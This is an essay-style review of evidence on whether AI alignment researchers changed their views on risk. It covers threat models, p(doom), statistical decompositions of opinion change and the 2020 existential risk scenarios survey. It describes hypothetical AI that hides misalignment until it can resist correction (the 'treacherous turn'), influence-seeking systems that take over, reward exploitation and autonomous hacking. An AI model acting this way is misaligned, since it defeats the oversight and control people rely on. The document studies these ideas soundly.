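# Measuring changes of view among AI alignment researchers: surveys, repeated polls and public retrospectives

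## The claim that alignment researchers changed their minds

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, and also the name of the research field that works on it. Leike and colleagues (2018) put the problem as a question in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" An agent here is a program that takes actions towards some end. Two years earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the first organisations to take up the subject, had posed a similar question in *New paper* (2016), which announced an agenda on how to design learning systems whose behaviour stays in line with their operators' interests as the systems grow more intelligent and autonomous.

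Many people enter the field because they fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power to decide its own future. Rohin Shah gave a cautious version of the case in *What's been happening in AI alignment?* Shah argued that systems smarter than people could come to dominate the world, as people came to dominate the habitats of gorillas. This would not have to end in disaster, but Shah thought there should be a sound technical reason to expect a good outcome, and that nobody had one yet.

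Since large language models arrived, a common claim has been that alignment researchers changed their minds about which dangers are likely and how hard alignment is. According to this account, they once expected a sudden and probably fatal conflict with a machine that had alien motives, then found that real systems behaved better than theory had led them to expect. Outsiders have good reason to care whether this is true, since someone who defended a view for a decade and gave it up because of the evidence is more persuasive than someone who never held it.

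### The worry before 2020

Researchers in the 2000s had no generally capable AI to experiment on, so they reasoned about idealised systems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes a turn in that decade from futurist speculation to the tools of decision theory and Bayesian probability. This approach persisted, and Drexler (2019) observed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligent systems had typically assumed a rational agent that tries to maximise a utility function (a scoring of outcomes). MIRI's technical agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, is an example of this style of research. Its topics included decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted) and Vingean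 reflection (how an agent can reason about a successor more capable than itself), all of which a researcher can study with pen and paper.

The best-known statement of the danger was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes the book's argument as resting on the alignment problem together with a sudden jump in an AI system's capability. Roughly, the argument is that designers give a system a goal, but human values are hard to write down in full, so the goal differs from what they meant. While the system is weak, people could correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved, so its best course is to behave well, and tests find no problem. Once it is strong enough to resist correction, it stops cooperating. Bostrom calls this moment the "treacherous turn".

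The suddenness matters because, if capability grew slowly, weaker systems would misbehave first, while people could still contain them and learn from the failure. With a sudden jump, the first system to really test the design is also one that nobody can stop, so the designers must get it right the first time. According to *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, many people who worked with AI saw alignment this way for most of the 2010s.

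By 2019, Adamczewski could already describe a line of argument, which he associated with Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, that dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but kept alignment as the source of the risk. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview, covered weak points of the older case, including what follows if progress is smooth. It was published in July 2020, only weeks after the language model GPT-3 appeared, so GPT-3 is unlikely to explain these doubts. The assumption that AI systems would have goals lasted longer. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) still began its outline of the standard argument with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, partly because such behaviour is economically valuable and partly because training may produce it unintentionally.

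### What language models changed

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, is a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast quantity of human writing to predict the next piece of text. The systems that had shaped earlier thinking learned differently. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, mastered Go by trial and error against itself. As late as 2019, according to Transformer, leading AI scientists were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. A model trained on a large share of what people have written starts with some grasp of words like "helpful" and "harmful", and developers can build on that grasp. But a model can understand a value without acting on it, and the older argument did not depend on the machine being ignorant of what people want.

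GPT-3 was also hard to use. David Krueger, an AI professor, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that it took specialised skill to get such a model to do things it was clearly capable of. This was a modest alignment problem, and solving it had commercial value. The fix that spread was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and brought the method to the general public.

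Researchers now had systems to run experiments on, a new version every few months, and employers who wanted the results.

### The claim as its proponents state it

The least disputed part of the claim is that the field's work has changed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (June 2025) describes empirical research, much of it on language models, as having come to dominate the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) measures the change using a collection of 323 events such as foundings, grants and publications. The share of events concerning foundations and strategy falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share concerning technical safety rises to about 60%. The 67% figure is less reliable because it represents six of only nine events recorded for those years. The compiler also warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. The shift in events doesn't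 establish that researchers changed their minds, since they may run more experiments simply because there is now something to experiment on.

Proponents disagree on when the turn began. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, dates a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic, empirical work to around the company's founding in 2015, and in July 2016 MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on machine-learning systems. Krueger says the pragmatic style spread slowly for some years and then surged from 2020. These dates are consistent if language models sped up a change already under way, which is a weaker claim than that they caused it.

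AI progress has also been gradual, with companies releasing many successive models, each a moderate step beyond the last. Failures therefore tend to appear while the harm they can do is still limited, and researchers can fix them and carry on. Transformer reports that the expectation of having only one try has been waning for this reason, though Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still fears that there will be too little time to learn from mistakes. Ngo, who is severely critical of where the field has ended up, grants that Christiano's forecast of a slower rise in AI capabilities has held up better than Yudkowsky's forecast.

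Some researchers are also optimistic. The boldest statement is Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which argues that the evidence from language models contradicts the "classical doom picture". Garriga-Alonso argues that models are hard to prompt into dishonesty, that they exploit flaws in their training scores less than expected, and that their written-out reasoning has never shown them scheming to take over the world. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever before. He was already hopeful in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the approach he favoured was "pretty likely" to work.

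The optimism has limits, as the title of Leike's essay suggests. He thinks that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and check what present models do. His colleague Evan Hubinger makes the same point at length in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He argues that most current models are pretty well aligned, and that the reasons for expecting trouble concern systems that people can no longer check. Ngo is harsher. When a commenter on an earlier instalment of *What just happened?* wrote that technical safety work had become surprisingly good, Ngo called the remark bizarre after recent incidents in which AI systems hacked autonomously.

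But Krueger writes that from 2021 onwards, established AI researchers who had shown no interest in extinction began coming to him worried about it. Anyone who describes "the field" as growing calmer has to leave these researchers out or count them as part of a different field.

### Threat models, alignment difficulty and p(doom)

A researcher can have a change of mind about several different things, and people often run them together.

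A threat model, which some writers call a "risk scenario", is a specific account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Hubinger presented three at the start of 2024. In the first, training on text alone produces a misaligned model once the model is large enough, and he gave this a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic. In the second, the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards accidentally favours a misaligned "persona", a character that the model adopts (10–15%). In the third, which he considered the most likely (20–25%), heavy training on long-running tasks in the world, such as managing a company, selects for agents that seek resources and power because these help with almost any goal. Someone could stop worrying about the first and become more worried about the third by the same amount, leaving their overall level of worry unchanged.

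Alignment difficulty is the amount and kind of technical work needed before people can trust highly capable AI to do what they intend. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale for it that others often use. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famously hard question in theoretical computer science) to impossible. Hubinger places alignment at the steam engine or below if it only requires training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty remains very possible.

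P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people define it differently. Transformer quotes three figures that differ in the outcomes they cover and the conditions they assume. David Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA, gives 5–8% for human extinction, assuming alignment makes no further progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 25% for things going "really, really badly". Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, gives 7% for existential risk from misalignment if governments coordinate and spend heavily on safety. Subtracting one of these figures from another is therefore not useful, and neither is subtracting two figures from the same person if the definition changed in between.

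A researcher's p(doom) can also depend on more than how difficult they think alignment is. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. On this view, the risk could still be high even if the technical problem turned out to be easier than anyone feared.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the story that evidence changed the field's mind depends on the following:

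1. The views that alignment researchers state now differ from the views that alignment researchers stated before large language models.
2. The same people changed.
3. Their accounts of their earlier views are accurate.
4. The people whose views are on record represent the field.
5. Their changes are separate responses to evidence.

It follows from these that evidence converted the field. A person converts when they move from one general view of the problem to another, rather than only adjusting a numerical estimate.

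Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Stated views may differ over time because pessimists left the field and optimists joined, without anyone changing their mind. Much of the evidence that particular researchers changed their minds is their own testimony, often given years later, so it depends on accurate memory. Even accurate accounts may be unrepresentative, since researchers whose opinions stayed the same have less reason to write about them.

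The premise that researchers responded separately to evidence requires, first, that they changed their minds independently. If ten researchers did so because they all trust the same colleague, their agreement carries little more weight than that colleague's opinion. The premise also requires that evidence changed their minds, and there are other possible explanations. Ngo argues that money, prestige and closeness to power made it easy for researchers inside AI companies to find reasons for doing what suited them. Krueger thinks the wider AI community took up alignment because the methods were useful for language models, and gave little thought to the risk of extinction.

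The argument also doesn't settle who is right about AI, because evidence may have changed many people's minds and still misled them. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger look at much the same models, but Garriga-Alonso concludes that current tools will probably be enough, while Hubinger concludes that the hard part hasn't begun.

### Six kinds of record

The records that bear on these premises differ in whom they question, and when.

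- Single survey: researchers put a set of questions to a group once. The answers describe opinion at that date and contain no earlier measurement to compare it with.
- Repeated cross-section: the same questions go to a fresh sample at each date. This can show that a group's average moved, but it cannot follow any one person.
- Panel: the same questions go to the same identified people at each date. A panel measures individual change directly, provided that enough of its members keep answering.
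- Recall question: a survey asks people now what they thought earlier, or whether they have changed. It is cheap to ask, and the answer depends on memory.
- Retrospective: a researcher publishes an account of how his or her own views have changed. It usually gives reasons, which surveys seldom collect, but the writer decides what to include.
- Dated statement: a post, interview or forecast preserves a person's view from the time when he or she held it. Later memory cannot alter it, although the speaker may have shaped it for a particular audience.

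One document can involve more than one of these. Hubinger's 2025 essay is a retrospective, and it cites a presentation from early 2024, which is a dated statement. A reader who has only the essay must trust that he copied the old percentages correctly.

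## Change in a group and change in a person

The same records can support opposite answers about whether alignment researchers changed their minds, depending on what kind of change one looks for and whether one looks for it in a group or in its individual members.

### Four things that can change

A researcher's opinion about the dangers of AI has at least four parts: a probability, such as a p(doom) or the odds of one scenario; the threat model they think most likely; the research they think worth doing; and a general picture of the problem that underlies the other three. This picture includes what kind of thing advanced AI will be, whether failures will come early enough for people to learn from them, and what evidence, if any, could show that a system is safe. Any one of the four parts can change while the others stay the same.

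A change of view should be called a conversion only when a person's general picture changes, because that affects how they read new evidence. If a new model behaves well in every test, a researcher who expects a treacherous turn learns little, since a deceptive system would pass too, but one who expects failures to appear early and in mild form learns a good deal. Someone who moves from the first position to the second will draw different conclusions from then on, whatever estimate they give today.

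The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used the word in a similar but stricter sense. For Kuhn, a scientist converts by moving from one paradigm to another, where a paradigm is roughly the shared assumptions and model solutions from which a scientific community works. He compared the move to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a duck suddenly sees a rabbit. He thought it had to happen all at once, though not necessarily in an instant, or not at all, because the two sides disagree about which problems matter and even about what their words mean. In Kuhn's view, people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved had a point, because being fixed in place was part of what they meant by "earth".

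Disagreements about alignment rarely go that deep, and a researcher may move from one overall view to another through many small revisions over several years. This can reasonably be called a conversion, so a workable definition compares the researcher's views at the start and the end and sets no limit on the time between them.

Changes in the other three parts are easier to record, but they are poor substitutes. A person's p(doom) can fall just because governments have agreed to inspect AI companies. It can also stay the same while their whole picture of the danger changes. The threat model a person ranks first is also unreliable, because a revision of a few points can change the order of threats they had rated closely.

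A researcher's general picture supports their answers to many questions, so a conversion should change several answers at once. If a researcher gives new answers about whether warnings will precede a catastrophe, what would prove a model safe and whether theory has to come before experiment, conversion is a plausible explanation. A single new answer is much weaker evidence of conversion.

### Three hard cases

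A researcher may give up decision theory for experiments on language models because experiments suit him better or because a company will pay for them. He may still believe that the hard part of the problem is theoretical and that his experiments will not help solve it. Anyone who judged by publications and job titles would then wrongly count him as having changed his mind. A better check is to ask what he would advise a colleague with secure funding and different talents to work on.

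Kuhn might have resisted drawing the line so sharply. He argued that paradigm debates are really about which theory should guide research on problems neither has solved, even though they look like contests over which has solved more. On that account, a sincere change of view about what is worth studying is close to a conversion. But a person can also take up different work for the salary, without changing their view of what is worth doing.

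A conversion with a poor motive is still a conversion. Kuhn observed that scientists take up a new paradigm for all sorts of reasons, usually several at once. Sun worship, for example, helped make Kepler a Copernican. A researcher who takes a job for the money and two years later sees the problem as his new colleagues do has converted, but not because of the evidence.

A researcher who now thinks a sudden takeover is less likely may also think catastrophe is more likely overall, so her answer about sudden takeover alone can make her seem less worried than before. Suppose she once gave sudden takeover 30%, a slow loss of human control 10% and no catastrophe 60%. She then reads something that raises her figure for slow loss of control to 40%. If she has learnt nothing about the relative likelihood of the other two outcomes, their figures must shrink in proportion, to 20% and 40%, to keep the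 total at 100%. She still thinks sudden takeover is half as likely as no catastrophe, but its probability has fallen by ten points, while her total for catastrophe has risen from 40% to 60%.

She has a new leading threat model, but whether she has also converted depends on why her figure for slow loss of control rose. She may have stopped thinking of the danger as one rebellious machine and started thinking of it as many ordinary ones. Or she may always have had both in mind and then read a persuasive paper about the second. The first figure would have fallen in either case, so its fall doesn't show which happened.

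A change of view is hardest to measure when the person had never considered the possibility before. There is no earlier probability to compare with the new one, and recording it as zero would be wrong, since the person never rejected the idea. An example in Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how large this first change can be. Someone searching among all the equations that fit into 32 bits has about 4 billion candidates. Raising one of them to a probability of 10% takes far more evidence than raising it from 10% to 90%. If all the candidates start out equally likely, the first step multiplies the odds by nearly 480 million and the second by 81.

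The point about sequence also applies to views about AI, although the figures do not, because nobody considers 4 billion hypotheses about AI. Much of a change of mind may happen when a person first takes an idea seriously, and a survey that offers respondents a fixed list of scenarios will record only what comes afterwards.

Whether the new idea amounts to a conversion depends on how it affects the person's existing views. If it only adds to a list of dangers, the person has extended their view and kept it. If it exposes a faulty assumption behind that view, they may have to replace the whole view. Someone who had no view before has formed a first one, which is a different kind of change. The established AI researchers who, according to Krueger, began to worry about extinction from 2021 onwards may have had no earlier view, or they may have considered the danger and dismissed it. Only a record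 of their opinions from before 2021 could settle which.

### A group's average and its members

Surveys mostly report averages, which can move when people join or leave a group as well as when its members change their answers. Economists meet the same difficulty with firms. A country's factories can become more productive on average because each one improves, because better ones open or because worse ones close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, separate these with an identity. Applied to a group of people who all count equally, it reads:

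change in mean = (S₂ − S₁) + (1 − w₂)(E₂ − S₂) − (1 − w₁)(L₁ − S₁)

Here S is the mean among the stayers (the people present at both dates), E₂ is the mean among the entrants, L₁ is the mean among the leavers before they left, and w is the stayers' share of the group. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first and second dates.

The identity is arithmetic and assumes nothing about how people think. At the second date the group consists of stayers and entrants, so its mean is w₂S₂ + (1 − w₂)E₂, which equals S₂ + (1 − w₂)(E₂ − S₂). At the first date it consists of stayers and leavers, so its mean is likewise S₁ + (1 − w₁)(L₁ − S₁). Subtracting the mean at the first date from the mean at the second gives the identity.

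Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 60% of whom hold some view A. Some years later it has 200 members, 40% of whom hold A, and nobody has left. The leavers' term is zero and w₂ is one half. The share holding A has fallen by 20 percentage points, although the number holding it has risen from 60 to 80. Here are three ways this could have happened.

| Veterans holding A, first date | Veterans holding A, second date | Entrants holding A | Stayers' term | Entrants' term | Fewest possible conversions |
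|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0 | −20 | none |
| 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −40 | +20 | 40, away from A |
| 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 | +20 | −40 | 20, towards A |

A survey that reported 60% support for A and then 40% would fit every row. The fall could have happened because newcomers disagreed with veterans and nobody changed their mind, or because two thirds of A's original supporters abandoned it. It could even have happened while veterans were moving towards A.

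The last column gives minimums because conversions in opposite directions cancel out. Net change is the number of people who took up a view minus the number who gave it up, and gross change is the sum of the two. In the first row, A's share among the 100 veterans stays at 60%. That could happen if none of them changed their view, but also if 80 did, with 40 giving A up and the 40 who had rejected it taking it up.

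To count conversions, then, an investigator needs to compare each person's two answers. Two averages are not enough, even when they come from the same people. The repeated polls of alignment researchers do not link respondents in this way. Asking respondents when they joined the field would be an easy partial remedy, and would be enough to tell the three rows of the example apart. It works less well once people leave, because then nobody knows what those who stayed thought at the first date. If 60 people in a field of 100 support A and 30 of them leave, A's share among the remaining 70 is 43%, again without any conversions.

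Even investigators with complete data can disagree about how much of a change to attribute to newcomers. Melitz and Polanec compare the entrants with the stayers at the same date, so the stayers' term is the change that would have occurred with no entry or exit. An older method compares everyone with the group's average at the start. The entrants in the second row match the original field at 60%, so under that method they contribute nothing and the veterans account for the whole fall of 20 points. For Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when productivity rose by 40% to 50%, Melitz and Polanec estimate that the older methods misattribute up to 10 percentage points of growth. In the example, a head count is safer to report than a "contribution", because at least 40 veterans gave up A whichever method is used.

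The full version of the identity weights each firm by its market share, so it includes another term for business that shifts from weak firms to strong ones when no firm has changed. Opinion is similar, because an outsider's impression of a research field gives most weight to the people who write and speak the most. If the optimists start to publish more and the pessimists less, the field will seem to have become more optimistic even though no one in it has changed their mind.

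### Philosophers who answered twice

Philosophy has the kind of record that alignment lacks. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers in 2009 on 30 questions, such as whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. In late 2020 they ran a larger survey that included the same 30 questions. PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that the surveys are named after, publishes several comparisons between the two dates. One compares staff at 99 departments in 2009 with staff at 100 similar departments in 2020. At those 100 departments, 648 people, or 27% of those invited, completed the second survey. Another compares the 2009 and 2020 answers of the people who took both surveys.

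The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers to one question, which tended to lower the share of people choosing exactly one. PhilPapers therefore reports a "swing", which is the change in an answer's share minus the average change across all the answers offered for that question. For example, if every answer loses two points, each has a swing of zero.

| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 to 2020 | Swing | Same people, 2009 to 2020 | Swing |
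|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariantism (what counts as "knowing" does not vary with context) | 31.1% to 21.0% | −7.5 | 31.5% to 22.8% | −5.4 |
| Externalism about moral motivation (one can judge an act wrong and feel no pull against it) | 29.8% to 33.2% | +4.4 | 34.7% to 32.6% | 0 |
| Some knowledge does not rest on experience | 71.1% to 74.8% | +4.3 | 73.9% to 71.5% | −1.5 |
| Consequentialism (results alone make acts right or wrong) | 23.6% to 21.3% | −0.5 | 29.4% to 23.7% | −4.0 |
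| Do not divert the runaway trolley | 7.6% to 11.9% | +3.1 | 6.2% to 10.7% | +5.9 |

The departmental figures shifted toward externalism about moral motivation, but the people who answered twice showed no similar shift, so the change in departments is not good evidence that individual philosophers were persuaded. On knowledge that does not rest on experience, the people who answered twice moved slightly in the opposite direction from the departments. They also moved away from consequentialism by four points, while the departmental figures barely changed. Invariantism lost ground in both comparisons, which is more consistent with persuasion, although among the people who answered twice, "other" answers gained more than any rival theory did.

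Bourget and Chalmers found that answers which did better in the comparison of departments than in the comparison of the same people were often those most popular with younger philosophers. They inferred that younger staff who had not taken the first survey explain much of the difference between the two comparisons, but not all of it.

They also noted that most swings among the same people were under two points, and took this to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. The support is weak, because a swing is a net figure. If a tenth of the respondents switched in each direction, the swing would be zero. The percentages also combine those who accept an answer with those who lean towards it, so a philosopher who goes from leaning one way to leaning the other counts as having switched, but going from firm acceptance to a slight leaning towards the same answer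 doesn't count as a change.

The largest swing among the same people may be partly due to a change in the questionnaire. The trolley question is whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The 2020 survey added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to save the five. Among those who picked a definite answer, the share willing to divert the trolley differed by about 12 points depending on which question came first. Some of the philosophers who seem to have changed their minds between 2009 and 2020 may have answered differently only because of the added question.

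### Planck's remark and its tests

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that is familiar with it, not "by convincing its opponents". On this account, the stayers' term in the identity is close to zero, and entry and exit produce nearly all of the change. Kuhn quotes the remark next to a passage from the end of *On the Origin of Species*, in which Darwin wrote that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and was looking to young ones.

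David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this on Darwin's own theory in a 1978 article in *Science*. They asked whether British scientists' ages in 1859, when Darwin's book appeared, were related to when they accepted evolution. Those who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it earlier. But they were a small minority, and among the others age was unrelated to how quickly a scientist accepted evolution. Ten years is also too short for one generation of scientists to replace another, so deaths cannot account for most of the acceptance, and Darwin's colleagues were more willing to change their minds than he had expected.

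The same test has given similar results elsewhere. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) applied it to the use of economic theory and statistics in the writing of history. Year of birth had a detectable effect on who accepted the new approach but explained less than 10% of the variance. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) describes a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics more readily than younger ones, arguably because their job security let them risk an unorthodox opinion.

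These studies address only half of Planck's claim. They show that older scientists are not much more stubborn than younger ones, but not how many scientists of any age change their minds. If few do, newcomers could still decide which view prevails.

Kuhn thought that some scientists, especially older ones, resist a new theory for life, but that most can be won over in one way or another, a few at a time. A historian therefore sees a gradual shift in allegiances, with no moment at which the whole group converts. Evidence can occasionally change a group's view quickly, though Kuhn considered such cases extremely rare. French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed after Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a white spot at the centre of a disk's shadow. Siméon Poisson, an opponent of the theory, had derived the spot from it as an absurd consequence.

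Much of the evidence for Planck's view concerns what scientists publish. Physics World's *Science flourishes when leading researchers die* reports a study which found that, after a star scientist died, papers by newcomers to the subfield rose by 8.6% and papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* covers nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and finds that papers by younger researchers are more likely to build on new ideas, particularly when a young first author works with an experienced last author. Neither study measures opinions, and the co-authors who published less after losing a colleague may not have changed their views.

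Sobchuk and Beheim cite a review that found mixed evidence for Planck's principle. They suspect the results are mixed partly because some studies look only at arrivals and others only at deaths and retirements. Their own study covers arrivals, departures and changes within careers, using 23,162 works of English-language fiction published by 6,177 authors between 1850 and 1940. They measured how much space each book gave to various topics, then split each topic's rise and fall among those three sources. Turnover among authors mattered more than change within careers, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. However, a novelist's subject is not a belief, and a writer can drop a topic out of boredom.

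The check they ran first, on simulated careers, is more useful for other fields. In one simulation, authors who started out around a certain year took up a topic and kept to it for life, and the decomposition correctly attributed the topic's rise and fall to arrivals and departures. In another, an event such as a war turned authors towards the topic at once, whatever their age, and the decomposition attributed the result to individual change. If language models changed alignment researchers' minds, people already in the field should show a marked shift soon after the models arrived, as in the second simulation.

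## Surveys on which catastrophe researchers expect

Such a shift would show up in a survey of researchers' threat models taken just before language models transformed the field and repeated some years later. The first survey exists, but no one has repeated it. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety or AI governance (how governments, companies and other institutions should manage the technology). They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%, and published a shortened account of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021.

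They chose people they considered prominent. Some worked independently and the rest at leading organisations, including MIRI, AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Partnership on AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. The organisations also included university groups: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and Mila in Montreal. The claim about changed minds is largely about these people, whereas most surveys of "AI experts" mainly cover others.

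### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide the probability among five scenarios. These were the scenarios that had featured most in earlier discussion.

- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the whole world, and the future then contains very little of what people value.
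- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Part 1 of the same essay: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. Cases that fit "Superintelligence" or Part 2 do not count here.
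- War: humans fight a war that destroys humanity's prospects, and that would not have done so without developments in AI.
- Misuse: one or more people or groups deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, other than in a war of the kind just described.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. Part 1 is the least intuitive of the five. Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, illustrates it with a robot policeman that is trained to reduce the crime rate and so makes crimes as hard as possible to report.

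The median answers for the five named scenarios were similar, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15–18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios", because some respondents gave very high figures. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

Clarke and colleagues saw considerable disagreement as their main result. They note, for example, that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and that 64% did so for at least three. These figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look, because 75 people who all gave the same lopsided answer would produce a figure of 100%. The spread around the average is a better measure of disagreement. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13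 percentage points. That is almost half the distance of about 28 points that would have resulted if the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option.

Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

If the disagreement came from rival general pictures of AI, one might expect people who gave a high probability to one scenario with hostile machines to give a high probability to the other. When Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about this, Clarke reported only weak correlations between some scenarios. But the format could hide such a pattern. Probabilities that have to add up to 100% tend to correlate negatively whatever people believe, because a point given to one option must come from another. Clarke and colleagues had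 also told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke thought the correlations might have been stronger without that rule.

The answers cover which catastrophe is most likely, but not how likely a catastrophe is overall. Astral Codex Ten gives overall estimates from a fuller version of the results that the authors had not published. The median respondent put the total risk at around 10%, and individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People who worked on policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers gave more to unsolved technical problems, a difference of perhaps 10% versus 15%.

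### What counted as a catastrophe

Some of the spread may come from the wording. Clarke and colleagues counted an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition included disasters that AI causes directly, disasters that would not have happened without AI, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

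Readers disputed this definition in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. LessWrong is a forum that many alignment researchers use. One reader imagined that nobody has built advanced AI by 2050 and that a nuclear war that year destroys humanity's prospects. If an aligned AI would have prevented the war, the definition technically makes this a catastrophe due to AI. The reply was that the authors had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who had answered the questionnaire, recalled being unsure whether to count them.

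Another reader objected to combining too much AI and too little AI in a single question, because one calls for halting research and the other for funding it. The reply was that the survey was meant to find out what respondents thought would go wrong, not what anyone should do about it. Schuett agreed with the criticism of the definition, but guessed that most participants had not thought of such cases and that the results were not badly distorted. He added that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive, and advised taking the results "with a grain of salt".

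The "War" option covers only wars that AI made catastrophic. Respondents who also counted nuclear wars that AI might have prevented would have had to put them under "other scenarios", leaving less for the five named ones. Because of this ambiguity, two people with the same expectations could have given different figures for "Superintelligence".

### The 69% who lowered one estimate

On one question about change, 69% of respondents (about 52 people, if all 75 answered) reported that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. The published results do not include how far they had lowered it or how many respondents had raised it.

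This is the only figure of its kind for the field before ChatGPT, and it seems to support the idea that the same people changed. But it comes from a recall question, and people's present opinions tend to affect how they remember their old ones. The first year also fell at different times for different people, so a researcher who had started in 2005 was looking back fifteen years, while someone who had started in 2019 was looking back only one year.

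Some decline would be unsurprising even if researchers remembered their earlier estimates perfectly. People often enter a field soon after an argument has impressed them, and in the 2010s that argument was often Bostrom's. If so, their first-year estimates were close to their highest and more likely to fall than to rise.

The survey's format makes a fall even more likely, because it asks respondents to assume a catastrophe. Suppose that in her first year a researcher put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with 8 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and 2 for misuse. She then read about influence-seeking systems and about war, and added 10 points for those. Her total is now 20%, and "Superintelligence" still has 8 points, but its share has dropped from 80% to 40%. Her survey answer would therefore halve, even though she thinks the scenario is just as likely as before.

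This probably happened often. Clarke and colleagues remark that almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had come to people's attention only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who joined the field in 2014 would have had one well-developed scenario to consider, and by 2020 there were at least five. It is unclear whether respondents took the question about change to concern a scenario's share of the risk or the probability that it would happen at all. If they meant the latter, new scenarios could still have lowered it, because an earlier catastrophe, such as a world war in 2035, might prevent anyone from building a hostile superintelligence in 2045.

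Clarke and colleagues similarly warn that respondents may now think other scenarios are relatively more likely to happen first, and have not necessarily lost confidence in a rapid rise in AI capability or in the original scenario's other premises. They also regret the label they gave that scenario, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios and they asked about only the best-remembered one.

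The survey's date is a stronger reason to doubt that language models caused the change. The questionnaire went out in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents who had joined the field by 2018 were describing a period of at least two years, and GPT-3 had been public for at most about three months of it. Most of the change they reported must have come earlier, which is consistent with the criticisms of the older arguments that Adamczewski and Garfinkel had been discussing by then. The 69% therefore suggests that researchers were already moving away from the classic scenario before large language models could have influenced their views.

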